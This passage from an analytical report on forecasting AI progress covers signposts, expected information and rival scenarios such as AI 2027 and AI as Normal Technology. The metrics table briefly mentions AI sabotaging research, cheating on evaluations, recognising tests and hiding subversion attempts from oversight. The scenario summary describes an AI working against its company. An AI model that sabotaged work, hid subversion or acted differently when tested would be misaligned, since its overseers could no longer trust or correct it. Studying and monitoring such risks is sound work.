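| Bottlenecked progress | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Early plateau | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Benchmark saturation would raise her probability of compounding acceleration only from 30% to 32%, even if it made the news. She would learn more if the benchmarks did not saturate, but she gives that only a 15% chance.

Two forecasters can disagree more after a diagnostic signpost than before it. Suppose one starts at 60% for compounding acceleration, 30% for bottlenecks and 10% for a plateau, while the other starts at 10%, 50% and 40%. Both agree on how likely A is under each scenario. If A happens, the first forecaster's probability for compounding acceleration rises to 81% and the second's to 27%, so the gap between them grows from 50 percentage points to 54. But both have moved in the direction they agreed on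 beforehand, which they couldn't expect if they had only argued about the news.

The example has so far left out "none of these". Suppose the original forecaster reserves 10% for it and reduces the other three to 27%, 36% and 27%. How far A should move "none of these" depends on how probable A is under the unlisted mechanisms. "None of these" falls to 3% if that probability is 0.1 and rises to 22% if it is 0.9. In either case, a doubling makes compounding acceleration seven times as likely as an early plateau, so she can report the odds between the listed families with more confidence than the percentages.

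### Expected information

To choose between signposts before knowing the results, the forecaster needs a measure of how much she should expect to learn. She can begin with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For families with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

**H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)**

Entropy is measured here in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The forecaster's starting probabilities have an entropy of 1.571 bits, nearly as high as the 1.585 bits for three equally likely families.

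The expected information from a signpost is the average amount by which its result would reduce that entropy:

**expected information = H(before) − [P(seen) × H(if seen) + P(not seen) × H(if not seen)]**

Dai and colleagues use this quantity under the name value of information.

| Signpost | Entropy if seen | Entropy if not seen | Average entropy afterwards | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
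| A | 1.281 | 1.445 | 1.386 | 0.185 bits |
| B | 1.569 | 1.522 | 1.562 | 0.009 bits |

A is about 20 times as informative as B, but even A would remove only about 12% of her uncertainty on average, so she needs more than one good signpost.

Unlike the likelihood ratio, expected information also depends on how likely the signpost is to occur. Suppose signpost C is that a leading AI company dismisses all its human researchers by the date, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.001 and 0.001 under the three families. Observing C would favour compounding acceleration over either rival by 50 to 1. But C would probably not happen whichever family was correct, so its expected information is only 0.023 bits. A forecaster who tracks only such dramatic events may learn very little for years.

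McCaslin and colleagues used a measure of this kind to test their interview method. Eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability of extinction. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The result is encouraging but provisional, because the group was small, participants made some of the forecasts in under a minute, and nobody can yet know whether they will change their minds as they predicted. The method was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

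Dai and colleagues measured how beliefs changed after real events. They took their longer-term questions from Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and compared the average price in the 24 hours before and after each short-term question resolved. The best model's questions yielded an average of 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a random moment and 0.129 for the most informative moment, chosen with hindsight. Five of the eight models did not significantly beat random timing. Most of the models' questions were clear, but finding one that is also informative is evidently difficult, though newer models may do better.

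Bits don't measure how much each distinction matters to a forecaster. A government might care far more about telling compounding acceleration from a bottleneck or a plateau than about telling those two apart. It could combine the bottleneck and plateau families into one and recalculate the expected information.

### Fourteen candidate measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. The list is a useful place to look for observations that would separate these three families, although the metrics were not designed for that purpose and each still needs a threshold and a date.

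| Metric | What it would record | One weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as coding and replicating papers | The tests leave out much of real research |
| 2. Team comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Does not show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
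| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies such as sabotage or cheating | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed for a fixed performance | Does not show the cause |
| 6. Staff surveys | AI use and speed-ups that researchers report | Reports are subjective |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | How much AI contributes to decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's part |
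| 8. Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity | Misses thinking away from the computer |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, and when reviewers found them | Companies may define defects differently |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | AI systems may hide them |
| 11. Researcher headcount | Numbers, seniority and spread of performance | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
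| 12. Compute distribution | Computing used for training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Demand from customers affects it |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Chip prices and larger training runs affect it |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

Metrics 7, 12, 13 and 14 mainly measure how far automation has gone, so they have the same limitation as the share of code that AI writes. Metrics 3, 4, 9 and 10 concern oversight, which matters for safety under any family, but they would do little to tell these three apart.

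Compute efficiency is the most direct measure of pace on the list, but it can't show whether the best achievable performance is rising. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which scoring 50% takes less compute every year while the top score stays at 75%. That would be compatible with an early plateau, so a forecaster should also record the top score.

Metrics distinguish the scenarios better in combination. If companies hand most of their research tasks to AI but efficiency improves no faster than before, both bottlenecks and a fizzle become more likely. If they hand over those tasks and efficiency improves much faster, an explosion or an expanding pie becomes more likely. Data on how researchers spend their time could then help to tell those two apart, because under an expanding pie people would keep moving into new kinds of work. The time-tracking software would need an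 "other" category to capture that new work.

The number of human researchers is harder to interpret. A collapse would be good evidence of deep automation, but a stable or rising number would be much weaker evidence against it, because AI tools can make each researcher more valuable until the last human tasks disappear.

The metrics also have no thresholds for action. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, ask what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish similar figures, but that neither has proposed levels that would trigger limits. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must explain it without AI assistance. The work would stop until they could do so.

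The share of teams that pass such audits could be a signpost, since human understanding should fall towards zero in an explosion. A low share would be only moderate evidence of an explosion, because people can also lose track of AI-written code when they rush or when there is too much of it.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people worry about. Signposts have the same problem. A forecaster can reduce it by using several measures with different weaknesses, but then has to be careful about how to count them.

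### Counting one observation twice

Suppose the forecaster sees signpost A, and then a second report of a doubling that relies on the same data. If she updates again as though the report were independent, her probability of compounding acceleration rises from 58% to 79% without any new evidence.

Weak signposts can mislead her in the same way. One saturated benchmark favours compounding acceleration over an early plateau by only 0.9 to 0.8. If she treats ten saturated benchmarks as ten independent observations, the ratio becomes about 3.2 to 1. That ratio is too high because similar skills help on many benchmarks, so once a few have saturated, the others probably will too.

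Chan and colleagues point out that metric 2 shares many of metric 1's weaknesses because both depend on evaluations. Metric 5 also depends on evaluations, so if test questions have leaked into the training data, all three could look better at once. Leaked questions would not affect staff surveys or spending figures, although a company could still influence those.

She should estimate how probable the second observation is under each family, given that the first has already happened. If the second was bound to follow under every family, its likelihood ratio is 1 and she should ignore it. When these probabilities are too hard to estimate, she can treat related measures as one signpost, for example by requiring two out of three to pass their thresholds. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes similar advice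 in its instructions for writing subquestions, which should be diverse and not variations on one original question.

### Details that make a story less likely

Every detail added to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Suppose that if compounding acceleration happens, which has a 30% chance, there is a 60% chance that it happens first in an American company. Given that, suppose there is a 25% chance that it begins in 2028, and given both, a 50% chance that the company keeps its best model secret for six months. The scenario with all three details has a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50, or about 2%. Because of the unpacking effect, it may still feel more likely than compounding acceleration alone.

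Details also make bad signposts, because a story can get them wrong even when its family is right. Critics may treat a missed detail as a refutation, and supporters may treat a lucky guess about the country as evidence for the mechanism. Writers can reduce this confusion by marking which events follow from the mechanism and which were added to make the story readable. The added events can be useful for planning, but only those that follow from the mechanism should change the probability of the family.

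### Signposts that arrive too late

In the *Conditional Trees* project, superforecasters rated one question as much more informative than the others. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The answer would certainly be informative, but a yes would come only after the deaths had occurred.

Less dramatic signposts can be late too. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened, when there may be much less time to intervene. Headcount is a likely example, since a company could sideline its researchers some time before its hiring figures changed. Tests of AI capabilities tend to give earlier warning, because a system must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it. But they are less closely tied to what companies do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a shorter post of the same title as the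 paper, adds that even the tests behind METR's time horizons can saturate quickly, although their designers meant them not to. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.)

If the threshold for an observation is slightly too strict, it can miss the informative moment. One Polymarket question that Dai and colleagues studied was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One AI model proposed watching for police to identify or arrest a suspect, and another proposed waiting until a suspect had been arrested and charged. The market's forecast shifted by 0.135 bits when police arrested two suspects, but by only 0.002 bits when formal charges followed four days later.

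Forecasters can often get an earlier warning by accepting a weaker one. Suppose signpost D is that AI speeds up development by at least 25% by the end of 2027, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 under the three families. D yields 0.13 bits of information, about 70% of what A yields, but a year earlier. Because D and A are not independent, the forecaster must reconsider how likely A is under each family after seeing D.

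The right date depends on who will use the forecast. A government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law should work back from when it would need the law. McCaslin and colleagues first planned to ask about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these dates did not suit people who expected rapid AI progress, so the interviewers let participants choose their own.

Forecasters can miss a sudden change even with a well-timed set of signposts. If a single human task is slowing otherwise automated research, most of the metrics may look steady for years. Automating that task would hardly change those metrics, but it could greatly accelerate progress. Forecasters who see such a bottleneck should therefore add a signpost for it, such as AI systems choosing research directions as well as senior researchers do.

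### Figures that companies control

AI companies would have to supply the data for most of the 14 metrics. Toner and colleagues describe current disclosure as patchy and voluntary, and note that companies may choose what to share to attract investment. Chan and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A forecaster would need to know which incentive is stronger before correcting for exaggeration.

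If a company gains a real advantage from automated research, it may keep its best model private for longer, so outside tests of public models could fall behind just as the company's internal progress accelerates. Independent groups could help by running staff surveys to a common standard or by checking companies' figures, as some already do with benchmark results.

Forecasters should also decide in advance what missing data would mean. Suppose a company has published its efficiency figures every quarter and then stops. A forecaster might give this a probability of 0.4 under compounding acceleration, when the figures would be most sensitive, and 0.2 under each of the other families. The silence would raise the probability of compounding acceleration from 30% to 46%. Those numbers are guesses, and a new legal team could explain the silence equally well. But if she has written nothing down beforehand,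 she will probably read the silence as support for what she already believed.

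## Which rival AI scenarios have been published, and do their signposts discriminate?

Several groups have published AI scenarios since the start of 2025, and some deliberately wrote rival ones. The two works most often contrasted, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, came from separate teams in April 2025. They disagree about a great deal, but they answer slightly different questions.

### The best-known pair

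*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells a single story with dated events. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to write its code and then to do its research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so the acceleration compounds. In early 2026, AI assistants make the company's algorithmic progress about 50% faster. By autumn 2027, they make it about 50 times as fast.

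The story splits in October 2027, after a leak reveals signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against the company. In one ending, a committee of executives and officials lets the work continue, and AI systems later wipe out humanity. In the other, the committee slows the work, and the company builds AI that people can monitor more easily. The endings differ because of a human decision, but both assume that AI research accelerates in the same way. Comparing them therefore can't show whether that acceleration would really happen, and testing it requires a rival scenario from outside the story. The authors invited alternative scenarios, with prizes for the best, and have since scored their own early predictions against events.

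*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and offers a framework with no dated sequence of events. It separates progress in AI methods from the steps that must follow. Someone must turn a method into a product, people and firms must decide to use it, and its use must spread until organisations, habits and sometimes laws change. Each step can only happen so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

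"AI as Normal Technology" compares the spread of AI to that of electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. The essay also reports that most of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

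Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so the two works only partly conflict. If AI made AI research ten times faster in 2027 but hospitals and law firms still needed decades to change how they work, Kokotajlo's team would be right about AI speeding up research inside the laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about diffusion.

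Narayanan and Kapoor disagree directly with *AI 2027* on other points. They think AI's role in AI development will probably grow gradually, with no distinct moment when self-improvement takes off. They also expect people to keep control of very capable systems, and supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, while rivalry between the United States and China drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*.

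### Two predictions from the normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, but they offer two predictions as tests. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit on both tasks because so much of the outcome is unpredictable.

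The forecasting test is much more informative if AI systems beat good human teams by a wide margin, because the claim about human limits would then probably be wrong. If they don't, elections may simply be too random for anyone to forecast much better, however intelligent they are. That result would therefore be only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, particularly before late 2027, when the story's most powerful systems appear. The prediction also needs a margin and a date. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it needs care, since it isn't clear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

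They explain why a persuasion test must require a real sacrifice. In one study of AI models, the largest sacrifice some participants faced was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. But they set no minimum sacrifice, so two people could reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

Benchmarks can do little to settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI progress to climbing a mountain with false summits, where solving each benchmark reveals what it failed to measure. This fairly describes much of the field's history, but anyone who accepts it can explain away every new record. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring how intensively people use AI and whether it replaces workers or assists them. The share of working hours spent using AI would be a reasonable signpost for diffusion because it already has a baseline. It would need adjusting for AI agents,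 which work with little supervision, since a worker who hands over a whole task may spend fewer hours with AI than one who asks it questions all day.

### Sets written as rivals

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Steve Newman (2025) described both the slowest and the fastest progress he could seriously defend, and used the differences between them to draw up a list of indicators. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

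*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contains five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the stories in full. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, contains five more, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

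The technology publisher O'Reilly contrasted an "economic singularity", in which AI soon does most cognitive work, with the normal technology view. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) gives three projections for the next 36 months and tracks signals to judge which one is happening.

| Set | Scenarios | When they diverge | Probabilities | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
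| *AI 2027* | One story, two endings | October 2027 | For the dates of some milestones | Dated events and speed-ups |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | One framework | No dated plot | None | None for its two main predictions |
| Newman | Slow and fast | During 2025 and 2026 | None | Few |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five, with ten endings | Varies; some share an opening | None | Numerical definitions, mostly undated |
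| Government Office for Science | Five, on three paths | After 2028, on capability | None | Five-point scales for 2030 |
| O'Reilly | Economic singularity and normal technology | No fixed date | None | None |
| appliedAI Institute | Three speeds of progress | Between 2026 and 2029 | 5%, 50% and 45% | Many, with published readings |

### Speeds and mechanisms

Newman's two timelines rest on different mechanisms. In the slow one, AI becomes excellent at well-defined problems with clear answers, but these are only part of anyone's job, so the remaining work limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). AI makes researchers about twice as productive but does not supply the new ideas they need. In the fast one, AI systems generate their own training data and do much of the engineering. Computing power can then substitute for both data and talent, and the gains compound. Because Newman chose the two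 extremes, a forecaster who used only his pair would have no scenario that matches a moderate result.

Three of the Centre's five scenarios, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, share a mechanism of progress in which AI speeds up AI research. They differ mainly in how governments and companies respond, so strong evidence of compounding acceleration would not show which of the three to expect. In the fourth scenario, Plateau, companies run out of good data and investors lose patience. In the fifth, Big AI, agents become very useful but still need human oversight.

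The Government Office for Science wrote two slow scenarios that reach the same level of capability for different reasons. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limited computing power, limits to current AI designs and poor data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, it slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. A slowdown alone would not show a forecaster which scenario was unfolding, but a slowdown while chips were plentiful would favour Slow Burn.

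The appliedAI Institute distinguishes its projections only by the speed of progress. This makes them easier to compare with events, but its accelerated projection could result from further scaling, a new kind of AI design or AI that improves AI research. The cause matters because rapid progress from a single new design might soon run out, whereas progress from AI that improves AI research might keep accelerating.

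The sets also share sources. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, and used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for most of its own estimates. The resemblance between *AI 2027* and Take-off is therefore not independent evidence for either. Both the Government Office for Science and the appliedAI Institute refer to METR's time horizons, so an error in that measure could affect several sets.

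### When the stories diverge

The Centre for Future Generations deliberately gave some of its scenarios the same opening text, up to the event that separates them. Even Plateau and Big AI have similar first months. By late 2025, accountants in Plateau use AI agents every day and game developers manage several coding agents, while agents in Big AI assess financial risks and analyse property.

In the Big AI scenario, agents make AI research 50% faster by early 2026 than it was with 2024 systems. *AI 2027* describes nearly the same speed-up at about the same time, although it measures the gain against work without AI assistants. *AI 2027* then continues to superintelligence within two years, while Big AI continues to an economy in which a few companies sell imperfect agents. A reliable measurement of a 50% speed-up in early 2026 would have supported both scenarios equally.

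Plateau and Big AI diverge more clearly later in 2026. In Plateau, a shortage of data and investment prevents companies from training ever-larger models by the end of the year. In Big AI, American companies reach new milestones every month. These expectations are dated and nearly opposite, so they could make good signposts. But Özcan and colleagues also include a trade war and a probable American recession in Plateau. Either could stop investment even if more data and computing would still improve AI, so a fall in investment would not show that progress had reached a technical limit.

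Plateau has two endings, in which the same training run has opposite results. In early 2027, a fictional company starts the run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. The run brings only modest gains in the ending called A Bright Winter, but it succeeds and progress resumes in Decentralised Mayhem. The result of such a run would be excellent evidence about whether scaling still works, but neither result could count against Plateau as a whole. A forecaster should treat the two endings as separate hypotheses, because only A Bright Winter remains a plateau.

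The Centre also estimates that the computing power of the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, before allowing for a gradual slowdown. After one year, the largest run in Take-off would be only 1.4 times the size of the one in Plateau, a difference that would be hard to detect when outsiders must estimate the figures. The Centre adds that similar amounts of computing can produce very different capabilities.

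Its estimates for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, differ across scenarios much sooner. A score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre expected gains of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its gradual scenarios, which would mean about 0.8 or 0.85 at the end of 2025, compared with 1.21 in Take-off. But 1.21 was also the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus, so reaching it would have been weak evidence for Take-off, the most extreme of the five scenarios. The Centre describes its figures as demonstrations only, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed predictions if events differ.

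The British scenarios diverge even later on capability. Progress slows only after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. From 2029, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in Transformation Economy and surpasses experts at nearly all cognitive tasks in Take-Off. A minister following AI capabilities in 2027 would therefore have little basis for telling which scenario was unfolding. Slow Burn and Open Frontier also share a market correction in 2028, so a crash that year would not distinguish between those two.

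### Testing a plan or finding out which story is true

The Government Office for Science designed its scenarios for testing policies, so differences that appear late matter less. An official asks how a proposed policy would perform in each future. If it fails badly in one plausible future, the official can revise it without knowing how likely that future is. The Office therefore leaves out likelihoods and any future intervention by the British government, and says that the real future may combine elements of several scenarios.

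This purpose also affects which scenarios get written. For its earlier set, the Office began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Researchers removed the implausible ones, and experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. A varied set is sensible for checking a policy, but the scenarios were not sampled according to their likelihood, so three worrying ones out of five do not imply a 60% chance of trouble.

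The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. The team discarded those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. It also left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse. It did not consider these unlikely, but futures with misuse mattered more for policy. The remaining scenarios' probabilities must therefore add up to less than 100%. The team considered assigning likelihoods but decided that they would distract from the decisions leading to each future.

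Several of the Centre's definitions could still become signposts. For example, a developer is a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and an open model is powerful if training it took more than 10²⁷ operations. The definition of automated research is harder to use because it counts a threefold speed-up that AI could provide, even if no company deploys it. Outsiders could not observe an undeployed speed-up, and the companies might not know it was possible.

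Newman instead wanted to learn which course AI is on, so his scenarios must be mutually exclusive and differ early. The British scenarios don't have to meet either condition. O'Reilly was meant to serve both purposes to some extent. It recommends strategies that would work in either future, but it also lists news that would point to one or the other.

### Signposts that fit both sides

One indicator on Newman's list only weakly distinguishes his fast timeline from his slow one. He counts clearly superhuman scores on very difficult benchmarks, such as the advanced mathematics problems in FrontierMath, as evidence for the fast timeline. But in his slow timeline, AI also achieves "ever-more-impressive results" on FrontierMath, because mathematics has clear answers. Superhuman scores would be somewhat more likely under the fast timeline, since in the slow one AI also struggles with problems that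 take people more than a few hours. They would still provide little evidence about the kinds of work on which the timelines differ.

Another of his indicators, whether AI can carry out a request such as "draft our next marketing campaign", is much better. To do this well, AI would have to search a company's files for the product, the audience, the brand guidelines and the results of earlier campaigns. Under the slow timeline, AI should remain poor at such work because nobody has turned it into a tidy problem first. The indicator still needs a threshold, such as whether, by the end of 2027, experienced managers in a blind trial choose the AI's campaign at least as often as a human team's, when nobody has gathered the material for the AI.

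If AI was on a fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026, including at least one breakthrough a year as important as the arrival of reasoning models. These dates make his list more useful than an open-ended one. However, what counts as a breakthrough is still a matter of opinion, and he allows that AI's other strengths might compensate for one or two missing abilities. He also suspects that the most important indicator, how much AI speeds up AI research, might not be visible outside the leading companies.

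He raises a point that could help separate the fast timeline from Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption alone would not rule out a fast path, because AI companies could still be using AI to improve AI while habits and regulations delay its use in the wider economy. But if AI became as adaptable as a new employee, firms should have less need to reorganise before using it. A forecaster could record how long comparable firms take to put a new AI agent into regular use. As agents improve, that time should fall sharply if their abilities are the main obstacle, and only slightly if organisational change is.

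O'Reilly provides a clearer example of a signpost that does not discriminate. It expected the AI company Anthropic to sell shares to the public before its rival OpenAI, and called this "a very strong normal technology signal", reasoning that Anthropic was looking for paying customers while OpenAI was building far more capacity than it could afford. But the same passage describes Anthropic's strategy as a good one in either scenario. If so, a sensible company might follow it either way, and an early share sale would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A company that expected explosive progress might also sell shares to pay for more computing power.

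They also list rising energy prices near data centres as a sign of the economic singularity. But a power shortage, which they name as one of the practical constraints that could hold AI back, would raise prices too. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would need to know whether companies were still finding enough electricity for their plans at the higher price.

### Readings without likelihoods

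The appliedAI Institute comes closest to the full procedure. Its three projections are meant to be mutually exclusive, and it gives a plateau a 5% probability, a continued pace 50% and an accelerated pace 45%. It tracks AI design, agents, research automation and robotics, and publishes a current reading for each signal. AI-based methods produce the readings, and human experts review them. The Institute also uses the projections to sort proposed policies into those worth adopting whichever projection proves right and those worth preparing only for faster progress.

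Some of its thresholds have already been crossed. One signpost for a plateau was that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, would stay below 50%. The Institute itself reports a score of 84.6%, so that signpost can no longer favour a plateau. Because the Institute gives the other two projections a combined probability of 95%, it now mainly needs signposts that distinguish a continued pace from an accelerated one.

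Several of its thresholds fail to do this. It expects companies to deploy more than 50,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028 if AI continues at its present pace. But it also lists more than 50,000 deployments as a trigger for raising the probability of an accelerated pace. It associates the accelerated pace itself with more than 100,000 robots a year. The difference matters, as some invented probabilities show:

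| Projection | Starting probability | Chance of 50,000 a year | After 50,000 | Chance of 100,000 a year | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | 0.20 | 1% | 0.02 | Under 1% |
| Continued pace | 50% | 0.80 | 48% | 0.20 | 22% |
| Accelerated pace | 45% | 0.95 | 51% | 0.80 | 78% |

Reaching 50,000 robots would raise the probability of an accelerated pace only from 45% to 51%, because the middle projection already predicted that many. Reaching 100,000 would raise it to 78%. These figures may overstate the value of robot counts as evidence. The Institute reports that humanoid robots run for only one to four hours on a battery and that battery life is improving slowly, so AI research could accelerate for years before many robots appeared.

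Its trigger for research automation has a similar flaw. The probability of an accelerated pace should rise if several laboratories report that AI writes most of their research code. But the Institute also expects AI to do most routine engineering in the continued-pace scenario. It had already noted reports that AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although those reports did not separate research code from the rest. It is unclear whether the 45% already includes this evidence, so the next such report could easily lead to counting the same evidence twice.

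The Institute's use of SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults, is more confusing. The Institute associates scores approaching 90% with a continued pace and scores above 95% with an accelerated one, but elsewhere says passing 90% would strongly indicate the accelerated pace. It also uses the test to assess both agents and research automation, so one improvement appears under two headings. Some of the scores dated from early 2026, although the Institute last reviewed its outlook on 6 August.

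These faults are fairly easy to repair. The Institute already has dates, thresholds and people who check the readings. It would need to replace the direction it gives for each signal, such as "towards the accelerated pace", with the probability of the result under each projection. Doing this for the robot signal would have exposed the problem immediately, because the result would have needed a high probability under the middle projection.

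## What happened when opposed AI forecasters looked for near-term disagreements?

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, attended the July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for observations that would separate the two views, but all three were surprised that they couldn't find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed.

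They mention this in a footnote to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published in Asterisk in November 2025 with Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The rest of the essay sets out what the six agree on.

### What the two camps agreed on

Their agreement depends on a distinction between AI before and after "strong AGI". They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. All six think that AI will broadly be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed it within the next decade.

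Their shared forecasts for the next few years include these:

- As AI automates parts of AI research, other parts will hold it back, so research will speed up, but not dramatically.
- Most existing benchmarks will soon saturate. By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could possibly outscore the best people on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
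- At the start of 2029, people will still be doing most jobs in a world much like that of 2025, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Some of this agreement is worded vaguely enough that it could hide large differences. The six write that saturation by 2027 or 2028 is "possible", and that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book the flight. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it an 80% chance could both sign a statement like that. If the event happened, it would favour the second person's forecast by 4 to 1.

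The forecast about strong AGI hides a similar difference. The *AI 2027* forecasters accept it "only barely". When they wrote the essay, their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. As a made-up example, suppose one forecaster gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 1%. Both would say it probably won't arrive by then. If it did, the result would favor the first forecast by 40 to 1. If it didn't, the result would favor the second by 99 to 60, or about 1.7 to 1. Reaching 2029 without strong AGI would therefore be weak evidence for the normal technology view.

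The two camps also expect similar benchmark scores but draw different conclusions from them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could fix software faults in a benchmark better than any person and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* camp thinks the gap between scores and usefulness is smaller, and it treats some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. This is a near-term disagreement, but higher scores can't resolve it. Researchers would have to measure the gap, for example by checking how much of an engineer's job an AI system can take over once it has saturated a software engineering benchmark.

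Another footnote qualifies the main point of agreement. The *AI 2027* camp thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it takes a long time to get from matching people at many jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs. The two views could diverge during that period, which the essay barely discusses. One reader asked in the comments whether AI would still count as normal if it did 60–70% of AI research tasks by 2027 while people supplied the creative ideas. Either camp could plausibly cite that outcome as support for its view.

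The six also agree on a good deal of policy. They want independent audits, whistleblower protection and governments that can follow what AI companies are doing, and they don't want current AI systems to control anything critical. They say that metrics for telling the two futures apart in advance would be an important contribution, and that they are working on some together.

### Two accounts of the same failure

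Toner and colleagues explain the workshop's difficulty differently. They say each side has assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence, as in the replies about mice, keyboards and easily specified tasks. They add that, more generally, when nobody has yet seen a major bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether one exists but hasn't taken effect.

Overlapping forecasts and protective assumptions are separate problems. If both sides expect the same events, neither will meet contrary evidence that it has to explain away. If they have protective assumptions, they might forecast quite different events and still not change their minds afterwards. More precise questions would help with overlap only if it is partly an illusion. Dealing with protective assumptions would require people to commit in advance to what an observation would mean.

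Workshop participants identified one dispute that data could help resolve. Some found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at many other things too. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. It also depends on how much a field requires trial and error, where the result of one experiment shapes the next. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, and how useful training in simulation is in the real world.

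### What would change Narayanan's mind

The same dispute had come up three months earlier, when Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), discussed what might prove each of them wrong. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Narayanan argued that AI must learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real work, and that this limits how fast it can develop. Cotra asked what would happen if AI could learn mainly from games, code and simulations and then transfer those skills to messier tasks.

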